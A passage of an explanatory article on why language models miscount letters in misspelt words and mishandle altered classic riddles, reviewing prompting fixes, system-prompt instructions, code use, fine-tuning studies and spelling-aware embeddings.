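| Mistral | 22.1% | 27.5% | 5.4 | 8 |
| Llama | 30.9% | 35.6% | 4.7 | 7 |

All five improved, but even Qwen still got 44% of the puzzles wrong. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also claim that commercial models improved by about 10%, but they give no scores. They had refined the prompt by adding a rule whenever they noticed a new kind of mistake. If they did this on the same puzzles they used for testing, part of the gain may not carry over to other puzzles.

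Some of the rules could also do harm. The prompt forbids outside knowledge, but a model needs some, such as the fact that lions can survive three days without food.

Yan and colleagues tested a prompt that guaranteed the questions contained no errors and asked for a strictly literal reading. It helped only a little on the altered problems and lowered the average score on the originals by about three points. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the originals fell from 82% to 44%. Yan and colleagues found that models often became too strict about wording. When asked whether a game was fair, for example, the models questioned the definition of fairness and gave no definite answer.

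GPT-4.5 showed a similar trade-off on 57 pairs of picture problems, many based on famous visual illusions. The literal-reading prompt raised its score on the altered pictures from 18% to 41% and lowered its score on the originals from 91% to 77%. The prompt may be worth using when a user knows a question has been altered. A developer can't know this in advance, and most users probably ask the ordinary version.

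Yan and colleagues also put worked examples in the prompt. These are the average gains of nine models on the altered text problems:

| Addition to the prompt | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The original problem and its solution | 5.2 |
| The original problem, its solution and the literal-reading prompt | 12.5 |
| One other altered problem and its solution | 3.8 |
| Five other altered problems and their solutions | 10.3 |

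The best score was 49%, which o1 reached when given both the original problem and the literal-reading prompt. This is still far below its 86% on the original problems. Adding the original problem is also of little practical use, because someone must first recognise which famous problem the question resembles. Five unrelated examples avoid this drawback but make every prompt longer.

Models improved most on the problems without a solution. The literal-reading prompt and one example of another unsolvable problem together raised the average score by 27 points. GPT-4.5 went from 13% to 58%, but DeepSeek-R1 rose only from 3% to 11%. Some of this gain may come from models becoming more likely to call any problem unsolvable, which scores on unsolvable problems alone can't measure.

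### Anthropic's instructions for counting and puzzles

In 2025 Anthropic used similar instructions in its own chatbot, Claude. *Claude's System Prompt* (Breunig, 2025) quotes one for questions about the number of words, letters or characters, which told Claude to think step by step and count them "by assigning a number to each" before answering. Breunig calls such lines hot-fixes, meaning quick corrections for known failures. Another was the instruction to quote every premise of a classic puzzle, which simonw tried on the surgeon riddle. Willison's copy of the prompt from 8 May 2025 gives the instruction's purpose as "to confirm it's not dealing with a new variant".

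Both instructions come from the system prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. t28.dev's *Claude のシステムプロンプトを読んでみる* (2025), a developer's notes on the prompt, dates the published version to 24 February 2025. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, updates to these prompts apply to its website and apps but not to the API, which other developers use to access its models. Researchers who test Claude through the API therefore normally do so without such instructions.

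Breunig (2025), in *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions*, reports that by June the hot-fixes were gone from the Claude 4 prompt, yet Claude still passed the strawberry test. He infers that Anthropic had trained the new model to count step by step. That is plausible, but a narrow fix for the most famous counting question would produce the same right answer. The puzzle instruction may still have been needed. Even with it put back, Claude Sonnet 4 treated the altered surgeon question as a riddle.

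The published prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, from autumn 2025, contain neither instruction. It is less clear whether any 2026 prompt does. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. He describes changes concerning copyright, drugs and the style of replies, but none concerning counting or puzzles. An instruction present in both versions wouldn't be listed as a change, though. He also concluded from a conversation with Claude that Anthropic leaves parts of the prompt unpublished. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published error rates with and without the two instructions, so their effect is unknown.

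### Counting letter by letter

The counting instruction doesn't tell the model to copy the word exactly as the user typed it, which matters when the word is misspelt. After copying the word, the model can number the letters, mark the ones that match and count the marks. The table shows this procedure for "strawberrry", first with an exact copy and then with the familiar spelling.

| Step | Correct copy | Familiar spelling |
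|---|---|---|
| Copy the word | strawberrry | strawberry |
| Number the letters | s1 t2 r3 a4 w5 b6 e7 r8 r9 r10 y11 | s1 t2 r3 a4 w5 b6 e7 r8 r9 y10 |
| Mark the r's | 3, 8, 9, 10 | 3, 8, 9 |
| Count the marks | 4 | 3 |

In the last column, the only mistake is in copying the word's letters. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking made this mistake in the forum thread and then counted the listed letters correctly. Recounting can't correct it, because each recount uses the same wrong list. To find the mistake, the model would have to join the listed letters and compare the result with the user's word, and it might substitute the familiar spelling again then.

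Some models have spelled a word correctly and still miscounted its letters. GPT-5 Chat gave a number for "blueberry" before counting. A model that counts first avoids this, but it may still have started with a guess.

### How a first guess affects later reasoning

*The First Impression Problem* measured such guesses in three reasoning models. For each question, the model gave 64 immediate answers and one answer after reasoning. For questions with numerical answers, the distance between the guesses and the reasoned answer is

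$$D=\frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64}|g_i-a|$$

where $g_i$ is a guess and $a$ is the answer after reasoning. If half the guesses are 2, the other half are 3 and the reasoned answer is 3, then $D=0.5$. The last column of the table shows how much longer the model's output was for the half of the questions with the larger $D$. All the questions were about letter counts and were in Chinese.

| Model | Correct at once | Correct after reasoning | Extra length |
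|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.8% | 99.2% | 32% |
| QwQ-32B | 36.8% | 92.6% | 21% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 17.3% | 73.3% | 30% |

Reasoning corrected most of the wrong guesses, but the models wrote more when the guess and the reasoned answer disagreed. They first reached an answer after about the same amount of text whether or not the two agreed, so the extra length came mainly from rechecking rather than from harder questions.

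To test whether the guess caused the rechecking, the researchers deleted the question from the prompt once the smallest model had reached its first answer. On the Chinese questions, the model wrote 36% less after that point, and accuracy fell only from 73.4% to 72.9%. The wording of the question seems to have kept prompting the guess. But deleting an altered question would be risky, because if the model had copied "strawberrry" as "strawberry", the deletion would remove the only correct copy.

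The second experiment more closely resembles memorising an answer. The researchers trained the same model further (fine-tuned it) on 50 rewordings of a statement about one question, then tested it on that question. They used wrong statements for the 500 questions with the smallest $D$ and right statements for the 500 with the largest. As a control, they trained the model on statements about other questions.

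| Questions tested | Training statements | Average length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest $D$ | Wrong, about the tested question | 454.9 | 83.4% |
| Smallest $D$ | Wrong, about other questions | 355.5 | 89.5% |
| Largest $D$ | Right, about the tested question | 412.1 | 76.6% |
| Largest $D$ | Right, about other questions | 600.8 | 67.0% |

The wrong statements lowered accuracy by six points compared with the control, so the model's reasoning usually overrode an answer it had just learned. This is encouraging, but an answer that appeared on thousands of web pages might be harder to override. The questions were also ordinary. Reasoning helped much less consistently on altered puzzles, where the model has to detect that the familiar answer no longer fits.

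The researchers also tried several existing methods for shortening a model's reasoning. Training the model on short, correct solutions gave the highest accuracy on letter counting, raising it from 73.4% to 78.9%. However, the trained model's output was still 27% longer for questions with the larger $D$. The same method lowered accuracy on a mathematics competition from 63.3% to 50%.

### Counting with code

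Some chatbots can write and run a short program, which avoids the problem of tokens because a program works on individual characters. In Python, `"strawberrry".count("r")` gives 4. Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025) remark in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* that an ordinary program counts letters much more efficiently than a language model.

The model still has to run the program, and it may not do so for a question that looks easy. ChatGPT Voice, for instance, could have passed the question about "seventeen" to a more powerful model but didn't. The model also has to enter the word as the user typed it. If it enters "strawberry" instead, the program returns 3, which is an exact count for the wrong word and may look more trustworthy than a guess. Capital letters can also cause errors, since `"strawberry".count("R")` returns 0 because Python treats R and r as different characters.

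Code offers less protection against recalled riddles. A program can find the shortest solution to a river-crossing puzzle, but the model has to write the rules. If the question is about a farmer with two chickens and the model writes the rules of the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle, the program will solve that puzzle instead.

No one seems to have measured how often chatbots use code to answer altered counting questions, or how often they enter the word's usual spelling into that code.

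### Training on many words or on one answer

Conde and colleagues also tested whether training can teach a model to count letters. GPT-4o miscounted the r's in 15% of 7,790 English words. They fine-tuned it on the correct counts for another 7,790 words, and its error rate on the first set fell below 1%. They then trained separate versions on the letters a and m and tested every version on all three letters:

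| Model | Errors on r | Errors on a | Errors on m |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.25% | 12.98% | 11.77% |
| Trained on r | 0.74% | 12.61% | 1.60% |
| Trained on a | 8.42% | 0.44% | 4.85% |
| Trained on m | 5.28% | 13.00% | 0.55% |

Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learns how many r's each token contains. That would explain the improvement on r but not the one on m, so the model must also have learned something more general. It is unclear why this didn't carry over to the letter a.

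The study used dictionary words, so it doesn't show how the trained model would handle "strawberrry". Better counting should make "four" more probable, but "three" could still be the more probable answer if it is strongly memorised. Conde and colleagues didn't test other abilities either, and Xu and Ma's similar training had made Llama 3 worse at two related tasks.

In *The First Impression Problem*, training on the right answer to a question led to 76.6% accuracy on that question, while training on right answers to other questions led to 67%. A model evidently gains more from seeing the answer itself than from seeing answers about other words, so training on the famous question alone may be a narrow fix. This would fit ChatGPT's failure on "cranberry" after OpenAI announced that it could pass the strawberry test.

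The drop in accuracy after training on wrong statements suggests that such a fix could also do harm on "strawberrry", where "three" is wrong.

A more promising approach would be to train the model on famous questions, each paired with an altered version that has a different answer. To predict both answers well, the model would have to use the detail that distinguishes the questions. No one seems to have published a test of such training on famous riddles or letter counts. The closest evidence is that Yan and colleagues got a ten-point gain by putting five altered examples in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters.

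A fair test would need altered items that weren't in the training data, along with their originals and matched controls. Without the originals, researchers might not notice that the model had learned to treat every famous riddle as altered. Such a model would do well on the altered riddle in which the cowboy leaves on Monday, but fail on the original, in which his horse is called Sunday.

### Embeddings that include spelling

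Developers can also change the model so that it doesn't have to infer how its tokens are spelt. In the method that Rabe and colleagues call spelling bee embeddings, the embedding of a token $t$ is the average of two parts:

$$e_{\text{bee}}(t)=\frac{1}{2}\left(e_{\text{tok}}(t)+\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\tilde e_{b_i}\right)$$

Here $e_{\text{tok}}(t)$ is the ordinary learned embedding. The sum covers the first 16 bytes of the token, and each English letter takes one byte. Each $\tilde e_{b_i}$ encodes a byte and its position, so the model can distinguish "berry" from the same letters in another order. The constant $\alpha$ keeps the two parts at a similar size.

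In a small model, this change more than doubled accuracy on letter counting, to 27.4%, and raised accuracy at naming the letter in a given position from 10.3% to 16.2%. It adds almost no computation, and it improved general text prediction about as much as 8% more training computation would. But the improved model still miscounted nearly three-quarters of the time, and Rabe and colleagues didn't test models anywhere near the size of commercial ones.

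Better information about letters might help a model notice the extra r in "strawberrry". But the model would still memorise "three" from the same web pages, and there is no reason to expect any effect on riddles. Even the model with spelling in its embeddings failed all 100 tests of writing a word backwards. Like the ordinary model, it kept producing the normal spelling, such as "wheat" instead of "taehw".
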